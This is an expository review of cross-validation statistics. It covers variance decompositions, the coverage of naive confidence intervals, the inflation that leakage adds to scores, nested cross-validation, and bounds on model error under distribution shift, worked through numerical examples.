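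Let V be the variance of the test influence from case to case, T the variance of the training influence, and C the covariance between the two. A mislabelled case, for example, may count as an error when it is tested and also spoil the models that train on it, which would push C upwards. For k-fold cross-validation, the leading part of the variance of the mean is

(V + T + 2C)/n

The full identity is exact at every sample size. It adds terms for the joint effects of two or more cases, and O'Connell and Speiser give conditions under which these terms become negligible in large samples.

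Their formulas also explain what the fold variance leaves out. In ten-fold cross-validation each case belongs to nine of the ten training sets. If it makes the models worse, it makes nine of the ten scores worse, and most of this effect cancels when the analyst compares the scores with each other. To leading order, with folds of 100, the expected fold variance works out as

(V + T/81 − 2C/9)/100

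Suppose two procedures have the same V and a C of zero, but T is zero in the first and equal to V in the second. The variance of the mean is twice as large for the second procedure, so its true standard error is 41% larger. But its fold variance is only about 1.2% larger, which raises the figure after the ± sign by 0.6%. Readers who judge the procedures by that figure would think them equally dependable.

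The covariance γ now has a concrete meaning. It comes from the training data that the models share, and from each case having trained the model that predicts the other. In the running example it is approximately

γ = (800/900²)T + (2/900)C

where 800 is the number of training cases that two of the models have in common. Since C can be negative, γ can be too, and then the naive interval is wider than necessary.

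Refitting adds little to the variance in large samples if a model is trained to minimise the same smooth loss that the analyst reports. T and C then vanish as the sample grows, and the naive variance is right to leading order. Applying the Nadeau–Bengio correction in this case would make the running example's interval 45% too wide. One example is logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log-loss, since maximising the likelihood minimises the log-loss. But papers usually report accuracy or AUC, which few training procedures minimise directly. In one of their simulations, O'Connell and Speiser used a model that predicted probabilities by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases, and scored it by the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. The training terms made up 45% of the leading variance, and a formula that treats the fitted model as fixed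 would have missed that 45%.

O'Connell and Speiser's predictions matched the simulations well, with the measured variance between 0.992 and 1.060 times the predicted variance across 51 combinations of performance measure, cross-validation design and sample size. However, they tested only one type of model, on an artificial population whose known properties let them calculate V, T and C. An analyst with one real dataset knows none of the three, and O'Connell and Speiser leave practical ways of estimating them to future research. Their theory also holds fixed, or averages over, the randomness inside training, such as a neural network's random starting values.

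### Sampling variance and split noise

The identity leads to another useful division. If the analyst in the running example shuffled the same 1,000 cases again and dealt them into ten new folds, the mean might come out at 89.8% instead of 90.0%. O'Connell and Speiser call the variance from reshuffling split noise. Sampling variance is the rest, and comes from having drawn these 1,000 cases and not another 1,000. If the analyst repeats k-fold cross-validation R times with fresh shuffles and averages the results,

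variance of the mean = sampling variance + (split noise of one run)/R

Repeating k-fold cross-validation with new shuffles reduces only the split noise, which is usually already smaller than the sampling noise. In every shuffle, each case is tested exactly once and is used to train exactly k − 1 models, so the leading part of the split noise cancels. The rest depends on which pairs of cases share a fold. Close agreement between repeated runs shows that the shuffle made little difference, but not how much the result would change with another sample.

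The interval that *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring* reported, from 75.45 to 75.95%, illustrates the risk. The formula divided the standard deviation of 0.47 points by √15, as if three rounds of five-fold cross-validation had given fifteen independent scores. Yet the second and third rounds reused the cases of the first. With enough further rounds, this formula would shrink the interval to almost nothing without a single new observation. The Nadeau–Bengio correction, again only as a rough allowance, gives

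√(1/15 + 1/4) × 0.47 = 0.26 points

for the standard error, and an interval from about 75.2 to 76.2%. That is more than twice as wide, and no number of further rounds would bring the factor under the root below 1/4.

O'Connell and Speiser also conclude that leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme, provided that the sampling variance does not rise as the training sets grow. They expect ordinary models to meet this condition but note exceptions. Their conclusion contradicts the common view that leave-one-out has high variance because its training sets overlap almost completely. The overlap does make the scores covary, but the leading term, (V + T + 2C)/n, contains no k, so the total effect on the mean is the same for every number of folds. Leave-one-out also has no split noise, because there is only one way to leave out each case in turn. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations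 with 250 cases, the variance of both the squared error and the Brier score fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out.

Random splits do worse than folds in this respect because some cases end up in more test sets than others by chance. This disadvantage shrinks only as the analyst adds more splits.

The AUC is an exception to the rule that more folds are better. It compares positive cases with negative ones, and ordinary k-fold cross-validation compares only the pairs that share a fold. If 100 of 1,000 patients died, each of ten stratified folds has 10 deaths and 90 survivors. That makes 900 pairs per fold, so the ten folds use 9,000 of the 90,000 possible pairs. With more folds, each model trains on more data, but the share of pairs falls and the split noise rises. O'Connell and Speiser found a lower variance with five folds than with ten at every sample size they tried.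 An alternative is to divide the positive and negative cases into folds separately and hold out every combination of one positive and one negative fold. This covers all the pairs but requires k² models instead of k.

### When the naive interval is correct

In spite of all this, there is a proof that the naive interval is correct in large samples. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, established a central limit theorem for cross-validation. As n grows,

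√n × (cross-validated error − average error of the k fitted models)/σ

approaches a standard normal distribution. Here σ is the standard deviation of the test influence, or √V in the notation above, and the analyst can estimate it from the spread of the held-out losses. The result is essentially the naive interval.

The theorem is compatible with the work on covariance because the two concern different targets. The theorem is about the average error of the k models that cross-validation fitted, while the shortfall of γ arises when the target is the procedure's average error. Suppose a lucky sample makes all ten models better than usual. The cross-validated error and the ten models' average error both fall, so an interval for the latter need not allow for the luck. An interval for the procedure's average error must allow for it, because that average has not changed. Lei gives a condition under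 which the two targets can be treated as one. In O'Connell and Speiser's terms, the condition amounts to T being zero.

The theorem applies to large samples, so the small example does not contradict it, even though the estimate was 6 for both samples of three while the average error of the fitted models was 4.67 for one and 8.67 for the other. With 1,000 values, the fitted models' error would vary from sample to sample by far less than the estimate's standard error.

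The theorem needs the training procedure to be stable in a specific sense, called loss stability:

1. Train a model, then replace one training case with another from the same population and train again.
2. Measure how much the loss on a new case changes.
3. Subtract the change in the average loss over all new cases.
4. Square the result and average it over datasets and new cases.

The third step is needed because a change that affects every loss equally also moves the target. If σ is roughly constant, the final figure has to shrink faster than 1/n. Bayle and colleagues list many methods that satisfy such a condition, including nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and ensembles of models. For some common methods the figure shrinks as fast as 1/n². Even the rule that copies the label of the nearest training case is stable enough, although it makes no errors on its own training data. If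 the number of folds is fixed, as in ten-fold cross-validation, a weaker condition is enough.

However, a large-sample theorem does not establish how large the sample has to be. Bates and colleagues point out that it is unclear how the theorem relates to small samples, and that stability may fail with many features and few cases. Guarantees that hold at every sample size exist, but they are hardly usable. In one experiment by Bayle and colleagues, using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), the narrowest interval of that kind was 91 times as wide as the widest interval from their own theorem.

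### Two stable models, an unstable comparison

To compare two models, researchers often compute the difference between the models' losses on each held-out case and put a confidence interval around the average difference. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) proved in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that this method can fail even when both models are stable.

The reason lies in the size of σ. Loss stability has to be small relative to the variance that the interval is based on, so the quantity to check is

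r = n × loss stability/σ²

which must tend to zero. (A smaller value of loss stability means a more stable procedure.) For a single model σ² usually settles at a constant, because some cases are always harder to predict than others. When two models become more and more alike as the data grow, the differences between their losses shrink, and σ² shrinks with them. Being stable in absolute terms is then not enough.

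Bayle, Janson and Mackey worked this out for soft-thresholding, which fits a linear equation, then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. They compared two versions with slightly different amounts of shrinkage.

| As n grows | One model | Difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | Approaches a constant | Falls as 1/n² |
| Loss stability | Falls as 1/n² | Falls no faster than 1/n^2.5 |
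| r | Falls as 1/n | Grows at least as fast as √n |

They then extended both conclusions to the lasso, a widely used method that, like soft-thresholding, sets some coefficients to zero. The proofs assume independent, normally distributed features and a truly linear relationship. These are about the easiest conditions for a linear method, so difficult data can't explain the failure.

Their simulations used ten features, six of which had no effect on the outcome, and between 100 and 100,000 cases. The intervals for a single model behaved as the 2020 theorem predicts. The intervals for the difference were too narrow, and stayed too narrow in larger samples. The same happened when a second cross-validation, inside each training set, chose the lasso's penalty, as it would in normal use.

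The features with no effect caused the instability. When all ten features had a real effect, comparisons of soft-thresholding became stable, but a single useless feature is enough to make them unstable. A plausible reason is that a useless feature's coefficient often lies close to the cut-off, so changing one training case can determine whether it is set to zero. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients without setting any to exactly zero, and its comparisons stayed stable in the simulations. The paper makes no claim about other kinds of model, and it leaves open whether an unstable comparison always produces invalid intervals.

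Bayle and colleagues also offer a safer interval for the difference, which requires only that each model is stable by itself. The analyst computes a 97.5% interval for each model and takes the smallest and largest differences that the two intervals allow. Suppose a rival to the 90% model scores 91%, and both have a standard error of 1.0 point. The separate intervals run from 87.8 to 92.2% and from 88.8 to 93.2%, so the interval for the rival's advantage runs from −3.5 to +5.5 points. This interval is valid in large samples but often much wider than it needs to be, because it does not account for the models' tendency to get the same cases wrong.

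## Simulations and mass reruns: how far reported scores and intervals miss

Naive intervals leave out the covariance γ, which depends on the data and the model, so readers cannot work out from theory alone how misleading a reported interval is likely to be. Measuring that requires the true score or a good estimate of it. Researchers can get this by simulating the population, or by setting aside most of a large real dataset to estimate the score and treating the rest as the only data available.

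### A 90% interval that misses 31% of the time

Bates and colleagues simulated datasets with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. They fitted a sparse logistic regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, and computed naive 90% intervals for its error. These intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%.

In a nearly identical setting, the average cross-validated error was 41.8%, close to the 41.3% of new cases that the models got wrong on average. The best possible rule would have got 22% wrong, so cross-validation correctly showed that these were poor models. But the naive formula gave a variance 2.65 times too small, so the intervals needed to be √2.65, or about 1.63, times wider. A 90% interval should extend 1.645 standard errors to either side. These extended only 1.645/1.63 = 1.01 true standard errors, and a normally distributed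 estimate falls further than that from the truth 31% of the time, which accounts for the 31% above.

A naive 90% interval for an error rate of 41% on 90 cases extends about 8.5 percentage points to either side, but it should extend nearly 14.

The naive intervals missed less often on easier problems. With ordinary linear regression on 20 features, they missed about 15% of the time at 200 cases, and coverage remained poor until there were about 400.

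### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues' remedy, nested cross-validation, measures directly how far cross-validation is from the truth. In the running example of 1,000 cases in ten folds, it works like this:

1. Set one fold aside and run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 900 cases to get an estimate of the error.
2. Train a model on all 900 cases and test it on the fold set aside.
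3. Square the difference between the estimate and the test result.
4. Repeat this for every fold and for many shuffles, and average the squared differences.
5. Subtract the part of that average that comes from the small size of the test folds.

The last step rests on an identity:

E[(estimate − true error)²] = E[(estimate − test error)²] − E[(test error − true error)²]

The analyst wants the left-hand side but can't observe the true error. Both terms on the right can be estimated from the data. At 90% accuracy, a fold of 100 cases has a sampling variance of about 9 squared percentage points. If the average squared difference in step 4 were 11.5, subtracting 9 would leave 2.5. Multiplying by 9/10, to allow for having 1,000 cases instead of 900, would give 2.25. The standard error would then be 1.5 points, compared with the naive 1.0.

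Most of the 11.5 is noise from the test folds. Bates and colleagues needed about 200 random shuffles to get stable results, and their method fits roughly 1,000 times as many models as ordinary cross-validation. That took about ten seconds for the sparse logistic regression but would be infeasible for a large neural network.

The table gives the miss rates for the final model's error. All the intervals should miss 10% of the time.

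| Data and model | Cases | Features | Naive (%) | Nested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, sparse logistic regression | 90 | 1,000 | 28 | 13 |
| Simulated, sparse logistic regression | 200 | 1,000 | 21 | 8 |
| Simulated, ordinary logistic regression | 100 | 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Simulated, lasso | 50 | 500 | 22 | 12 |
| Simulated, lasso | 100 | 500 | 27 | 5 |
| Crime rates in US communities | 50 | 99 | 24 | 14 |
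| Crime rates in US communities | 100 | 99 | 17 | 9 |
| Telling corn from oats by radar | 50 | 174 | 14 | 8 |
| Telling corn from oats by radar | 100 | 174 | 12 | 9 |

Nested cross-validation corrected most of the problem, but some of it remained in the smallest samples. It also widened the intervals, making them 2.8 times as wide for the 50 communities.

### Coverage on 2,047 datasets

In the single-author preprint *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tested naive intervals on a much larger collection of real data, 2,047 public two-class tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 cases. Roth set aside half of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the resulting 95% interval contained the AUC measured on the half set aside. On average across three types of model, only 55% of the intervals contained that AUC.

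Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.776, to account for estimating the standard deviation from only five scores, raised coverage to 70%. Roth's preferred interval keeps 1.96 but does not divide the fold standard deviation by √k. Its coverage was 87% in a second run that repeated cross-validation three times.

These figures depend on using the AUC on the held-out half as the true score. That AUC is itself an estimate from a limited number of cases, and Roth does not subtract its sampling error as Bates and colleagues do. Since the two halves are the same size, their scores should be about equally noisy. The standard deviation of the difference between them is then √2 times that of either score, so even a perfect 95% interval for the true AUC would contain the held-out AUC only about 83% of the time.

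The small number of folds also affects coverage. The middle columns below show the expected coverage if the scores from the five folds were independent and normally distributed and the two halves were equally noisy.

| Interval around the mean | Expected, true AUC (%) | Expected, held-out AUC (%) | Roth's result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 × fold standard deviation / √5 | 88 | 76 | 55 |
| 2.776 × fold standard deviation / √5 | 95 | 88 | 70 |
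| 1.96 × fold standard deviation | 99 | 96 | 87 |

About 19 of the 40 points in the fall from 95% to 55% are an artefact of the noisy reference value and of using 1.96 with five folds. The other 21 points are a real shortfall, whatever its cause.

Bates and colleagues' tests on real data largely avoid this problem. After drawing 100 communities, for example, they had almost 1,900 others for measuring the final model's error. With 100 cases, their naive intervals also missed too often, 17% and 12% of the time instead of 10%, but this is a much smaller failure than Roth's.

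Roth recommends the widest interval for general use. With five folds, it is close to the interval given by the Nadeau–Bengio correction with the 2.776 multiplier, which extends 1.86 fold standard deviations to either side of the mean. But the rule does not adjust for the number of folds. In the running example, which has ten folds, it gives 83.8 to 96.2%, more than twice the width of the corrected interval. Splitting the same data into more and smaller folds would widen it further, even if the estimate became no less accurate.

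### How the same interval can be valid and still fail

The naive intervals that missed 31% of the time are nearly identical to the ones that Bayle and colleagues proved valid. The two results are consistent because the proof concerns a different target and applies to large samples and stable procedures.

The difference in target can't be the whole explanation. In a simulation with 100 cases and 20 features, Bates and colleagues also compared the cross-validation estimate with the fitted models' average error. The two were slightly correlated, at 8.5%, while the estimate's correlation with the final model's error was less than 1%. Yet the estimate was further from the fitted models' average error than from either the final model's error or the procedure's average error.

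Sample size and stability probably matter more. With 90 cases and 1,000 features, replacing one case can change which features the model keeps. When Bates and colleagues kept 20 features and added cases, coverage improved, as the theorem predicts. When they increased the number of features in proportion to the number of cases, the intervals stayed too narrow however large the sample became.

Roth's results are harder to reconcile with the theorem. Coverage was 56 or 57% in every size band, from datasets with fewer than 200 cases to those with 5,000 or more. Some of the shortfall should persist even on large datasets, because there are still only five folds and the half set aside grows only as fast as the half used for cross-validation. But a stable model on a large dataset should come close to the 76% in the table. Logistic regression, which is usually stable when there are many cases, had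 overall coverage of 56.3%, hardly better than the 54.5% for decision trees, which are less stable. Roth concludes that the variance formula is at fault, not small samples. That may be right, but the raw results are not yet public, so nobody else can check for another cause.

### When the mean itself is too high

Leakage shifts the mean score by letting information from the test cases influence the model or the choice of what to report, and a wider interval doesn't correct that shift. Roth measured the effect of leakage by running a correct and a faulty analysis on the same data with the same folds.

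| Fault | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the features using all the data | 0.000 |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Selecting features using all the data, with more than one feature per ten cases | +0.018 |
| Replacing each category by its average label, computed on all the data | +0.021 |
| Choosing the best of ten model configurations on the test data | +0.040 |
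| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |

Scaling with the test fold included matters little because scaling doesn't use the labels, and a feature's mean and spread are much the same with or without that fold. Misusing the test labels or test scores does more harm. So does duplicating cases from the rarer class before splitting the data, because copies of the same case can then end up in both the training and test sets. In samples of 50 cases, this duplication raised the AUC by 0.247.

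The ranking is plausible, but the sizes of the two largest effects in the table are uncertain. In the experiment on choosing a configuration, the correct analysis picked one of the ten configurations at random, so part of the +0.040 comes from choosing a better model. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the +0.040 in datasets of typical size. When only one configuration was available, the faulty analysis scored 0.021 lower on average than the correct one, although the difference should have been zero. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise would have averaged out over 2,047 datasets.

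The figure for random seeds is even less certain. In another experiment, Roth also took the best of ten seeds and found a gain of only 0.016 for random forests and none for logistic regression, whose result does not depend on the seed. In a third experiment, the standard deviation between random-forest seeds had a median of 0.0027, which implies that the best of ten would beat the average by only about 0.004. The estimate that 90% of the configuration effect is luck relies on the larger seed figures, and with the gain of 0.016, luck would account for less than half of the effect.

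Roth also reports that the seed effect practically vanishes by 5,000 cases, falling from 0.059 at 2,000 to 0.007. If it shrank with the square root of the sample size, as Roth proposes, it would still be 0.037 at 5,000. The larger sizes come from a different group of datasets, which may explain the sudden drop.

All these experiments used random folds. When the time order of the cases matters, random folds can raise the score further, by an average of 0.023 in 14 datasets with genuine timestamps.

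Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, listed 294 published papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Roth reports that their continuing survey had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. Published cross-validation scores therefore can't be assumed to be free of leakage, although these counts include only known cases and don't measure the share of all papers affected.

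### More splits and better-balanced folds

If the analysis is free of leakage, repeating it over more splits can make the mean more precise. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured how much precision this adds in benchmarking, where researchers compare learning algorithms on a common dataset. They used repeated random splits instead of folds so that they could add splits while keeping the test set at a fifth of the data.

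Their measure, the sample gain, is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of the repeated splits. It reached about 11 after 20 splits of real data. In simulations with 200 splits, it ranged from about 5 for ridge regression to 15 for random features, which fits a linear model to randomly transformed inputs.

These gains are larger than the Nadeau–Bengio approximation would suggest. With a fifth of the data for testing, that approximation gives a gain of

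1 / (0.2 + 0.8/20) = 4.2

after 20 splits and never more than 5. A gain of 5 is what testing a single fixed model on the entire dataset would give. Going beyond 5 is possible because the repeated splits also average over many different models, which evens out the mistakes peculiar to each.

However, the sample gain measures only the noise around the true errors of the fitted models, while the approximation was meant to also cover how those errors vary from one training sample to another. A gain of 11 therefore doesn't make a dataset equivalent to one 11 times as large.

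Eve and colleagues recommend splitting the data repeatedly, and they offer a way to predict from the first few splits whether more would be worth the computing time. But few researchers do even one round of cross-validation. In an analysis of reviews that the paper cites, covering 10,963 healthcare studies, fewer than 14% of the studies reportedly used it.

Distributing cases more evenly across folds can also reduce noise. If one fold in a medical dataset receives most of the elderly patients, the model tested on that fold will have trained mainly on younger people. *A Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift on k-fold Cross-Validation* (Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera, 2012) treats this as covariate shift created by the partition. It compares four ways of forming folds and finds that the amount of shift depends on the method. Methods that produced more shift made a single estimate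 less accurate and increased the number of repetitions needed to reach a stable one.

Balancing the folds in this way improves the estimate of same-source performance. But like stratifying by outcome, it can lower the fold standard deviation (the figure after the ± sign) without any change in the model. A low standard deviation from balanced folds is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than the same value from random folds.

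### Cross-validation against small test sets

A small, separate test set drawn from the same kind of patients adds little beyond cross-validation. Eertink, Heymans and colleagues (2022), in *External validation*, simulated 500 patients based on data from 296 real people with a type of lymphoma. The task was to predict whether the disease would progress within two years, using age, general health and three measurements from scans. The true AUC was 0.731. They repeated each test 100 times.

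| Test | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated five-fold cross-validation | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| Holdout set of 100 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.57 to 0.82 |
| Bootstrap | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| External set of 100 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.56 to 0.83 |
| External set of 200 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| External set of 500 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.64 to 0.74 |

Cross-validation came closest to the true AUC on average. Its standard deviation of 0.06 is the spread of single folds of 100 patients, so it resembles the figures for other sets of 100 and does not show that cross-validation is less precise than the larger external sets. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, had by far the smallest spread, but its interval did not contain the true AUC.

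Eertink and colleagues conclude that repeated cross-validation is preferable to a small holdout or external set of similar patients. They limit this conclusion to fixed models because the simulation did not include choosing features or developing a new model.

The external AUC changed when Eertink and colleagues kept the external set at 500 patients but varied the stage of the disease. It was 0.59 when every patient had stage 2 disease, 0.63 for stage 3 and 0.72 for stage 4. When they imitated a newer standard for processing the scans, the AUC stayed at 0.70, but the predicted risks became too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The cross-validated AUC of 0.71 ± 0.06 was the same in every case because it came from the original 500 patients.

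## Theory of distribution shift: why scores from one source cannot settle performance in another

Any score computed from source data alone stays the same whatever the target is, as the AUC did in the lymphoma simulation. Adding numbers to the pet photograph example shows how far such a score can be from the model's performance in the target, even with unlimited source data and no leakage.

### A rule that follows a shortcut

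Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and the classifier uses two yes-or-no features. The core feature, such as ear shape, indicates the right animal 80% of the time everywhere. The background is a shortcut that indicates the right animal 95% of the time in the source but 50% of the time in the target. Within each class, the two features are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

| Which feature points to the right animal | Source (% of cases) | Target (% of cases) |
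|---|---|---|
| Both | 76 | 40 |
| Only the shortcut | 19 | 10 |
| Only the core feature | 4 | 40 |
| Neither | 1 | 10 |

When the features disagree in the source, the shortcut is right in 19 of 23 cases, so the best rule for the source always follows the shortcut. That rule is 95% accurate in the source but 50% accurate in the target, which is chance level. A rule that follows the core feature is 80% accurate in both.

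Cross-validation on 10,000 source cases, with ten random folds of 1,000, gives no sign of the problem. The shortcut works about equally well in every fold, so the mean is about 95% and the fold standard deviation is about

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1000) = 0.007, or 0.7 points

The core-feature rule would get a mean accuracy of 80% and a fold standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Anyone who treats a high mean and a low fold variance as signs of robustness would prefer the shortcut rule on both counts.

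More source data would not help. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated outcome that depends on two hidden quantities. One feature tracks the first quantity in the same way everywhere, while the other tracks the second but changes sign between the two environments. A model that used both features had a squared error about 18 times as large in the new environment as in training, and the ratio did not shrink as the training sample grew. (The figure of 18 is specific to the simulation's settings.)

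Researchers have found similar shortcuts in widely used datasets. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the example of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which very few men are blond, so models trained to recognise blond hair typically learn to use gender. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, the training data come from three hospitals and the test data from a fourth, and artefacts of a hospital's slide staining can mislead a model. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that average accuracy can be high in such cases while accuracy on some subgroups is unacceptably low.

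An analyst who already suspects a shortcut can detect it in the source data. In about 500 of the 10,000 source cases, the background points to the wrong animal, and the shortcut rule misclassifies all of them. Recording the backgrounds and scoring those cases separately would reveal this failure.

Even that check is impossible if the two features always vary together. Keevers describes an experiment in which all the fertilised crops grow in sunny plots and all the unfertilised ones in dark plots. A model based on sunlight and a model based on fertiliser can both predict the yields well.

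Data from several sources can help distinguish shortcuts from stable features. For example, a shortcut may work 95% of the time in one hospital and 70% in another, while a stable feature works equally well in both. But *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) points out that the sources must differ enough in how the shortcut behaves. The paper also constructs cases in which the data contain enough information to find the stable features, but no efficient method can find them. These are worst-case results that assume a related problem is hard, so they do not show that ordinary datasets are this difficult.

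### How much the error can rise

There is a simple limit on how much worse a model can do in the target. Let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities of a case z, meaning its features together with its label, in the source and the target. Then

target error − source error = sum over all z of [q(z) − p(z)] × loss(z)

Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1. Cases that are less common in the target contribute zero or a negative amount, so leaving them out cannot make the sum smaller. Each remaining case contributes at most q(z) − p(z). The total of these differences is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Therefore

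target error ≤ source error + total variation distance

In the example, two kinds of case are more common in the target. Cases in which only the core feature is right rise from 4% to 40%, and cases in which neither is right rise from 1% to 10%. The distance is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. These are exactly the cases that the shortcut rule gets wrong, so the bound is exact:

0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50

The source data cannot supply the distance, because the same 10,000 source cases are compatible with any of these targets:

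| Shortcut right in the target (%) | Total variation distance | Error of the shortcut rule | Error of the core-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The shortcut rule is better as long as the shortcut stays right more than 80% of the time. A hospital that requires 85% accuracy could buy the 95% model with confidence if it knew that the distance was at most 0.10, but it would have to learn that from outside the source data.

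The bound can also be far too pessimistic. For the core-feature rule at a distance of 0.45, it allows an error of 0.65, although the rule's error stays at 0.20. The distance measures how much the distribution changes, but not whether the change affects the cases a given model gets wrong. Anyone who used this bound to choose between the two rules would choose the shortcut.

### What unlabelled target data can reveal

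Labels are often expensive, but a hospital may have thousands of unlabelled scans. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that separates what such data can reveal from what they cannot. In large samples it is

target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

The divergence measures how much the rate of disagreement between two rules can change from the source to the target. It is the largest such change for any pair of rules that the model class can express. In the example, the core-feature and shortcut rules disagree on 23% of source cases and 50% of target cases. No other pair gives a larger difference, so the divergence is 0.27. Calculating it requires no labels. Analysts can approximate divergences of this kind by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measuring how well it does.

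The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error that any single rule achieves in the source and the target. Here the core-feature rule achieves it, with 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. The shortcut rule's target error is at most the core-feature rule's target error, 0.20, plus the share of target cases on which the two rules disagree.
2. That share is at most their disagreement in the source plus the divergence of 0.27.
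3. Their disagreement in the source is at most the sum of their source errors, 0.05 + 0.20.

These sum to 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.72, while the true error is 0.50. With finite samples, the bound also needs an allowance for sampling error. For the 16 possible rules on two yes-or-no features, with 1,000 unlabelled cases from each population and 95% confidence, the allowance alone is about 1.02. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound excludes none of them at that sample size. The bound is more useful for understanding what transfer depends on than for calculating a guarantee.

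The greater difficulty is that nobody can calculate λ without target labels. In the target, each of the four combinations of ears and background makes up a quarter of the cases. The following two targets both fit that description, so their unlabelled data look the same:

| | Labels relate to the two features as in the source | The background says nothing about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the shortcut rule (%) | 90.7 | 50 |
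| Accuracy of the core-feature rule (%) | 58.0 | 80 |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The 90.7% figure is the average of two rates from the source table. The shortcut is right in 76 of the 77 cases in which the features agree (98.7%) and in 19 of the 23 in which they disagree (82.6%). Both the accuracies and the choice of the better rule depend on labels that the analyst does not have.

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) reports the same problem in simulations of a method that uses unlabelled data to decide which features to keep. Some pairs of shifts produced the same input distribution, but keeping a certain feature was better under one shift, while dropping it was better under the other when that shift was large. The method was equally likely to keep the feature under either shift, so its error fell between the errors from always keeping it and always dropping it.

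Making source and target inputs look alike does not solve this either. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), training methods that mainly match input distributions often align shortcuts such as background, gender or colour instead of the features that matter.

Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small where adaptation is worth trying. Their example is a spam filter that is moved to a new user. People receive different email but largely agree on what counts as spam, so one rule can do well for everybody. If λ is small, the source error and unlabelled data provide most of what is needed to predict the target error.

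### Reweighting the held-out cases

If only the mix of inputs changes, cross-validation can account for the change. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on one group of patients and 60% accurate on another, with the following shares:

| Group | Accuracy (%) | Share of source (%) | Share of target (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 30 | 30/90 = 1/3 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70/10 = 7 |

Ordinary cross-validation gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%, but accuracy in the target is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%.

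Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying each held-out loss by the target probability of its input divided by the source probability. With 1,000 source cases, the model gets 855 of the 900 in group A right and 60 of the 100 in group B. The weighted accuracy is

(855 × 1/3 + 60 × 7) / 1000 = 70.5%

The price is precision. The usual measure of how much information a weighted sample carries is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

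1000² / (900 × 1/9 + 100 × 49) = 200

So the 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 200 cases drawn from the target, mainly because the 100 patients in group B now account for 70% of the estimate. The standard error is roughly 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 target cases.

Sugiyama and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out version is unbiased for the average error of the training procedure on one case fewer. The key step is that weighting a case by target probability over source probability cancels the source probability, leaving an average over the target. The proof works for any loss, model or training method, but it needs three conditions:

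- The relation of label to input is the same in the source and the target.
- The inputs overlap. If the target contained a third group that was absent from the source, no weight could represent it. Sugiyama and colleagues describe their setting as "weak" extrapolation, into regions where training cases are few.
- The weights are known.

In one simulation, they fitted straight lines to 150 points from a curve, with most of the test points lying beyond the bulk of the training points. Ordinary cross-validation was heavily biased, and using it to choose how strongly to weight the training cases gave an average test error of 0.356. Using weighted cross-validation instead gave an error of 0.077, close to the 0.069 of the best possible choices. The results were only slightly worse when they estimated the weights from the data, including 100 unlabelled test inputs. But this problem had one input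 feature, and estimating the weights is much harder for images or long medical records.

A more flexible model can fit the relation well everywhere without the weights, but the analyst still has to choose how flexible to make it, because an overly flexible model has very high variance (*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*). Analysts usually make that choice by cross-validation, which is itself biased under covariate shift.

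In the cat-and-dog example, weighted cross-validation would estimate the shortcut rule's accuracy in the target at 90.7%, when it is actually 50%. The method gives more weight to cases where the features disagree, because they are more common in the target, but it assumes that the shortcut is still right in 82.6% of them. The method's first condition fails here, so no amount of data would correct the estimate.

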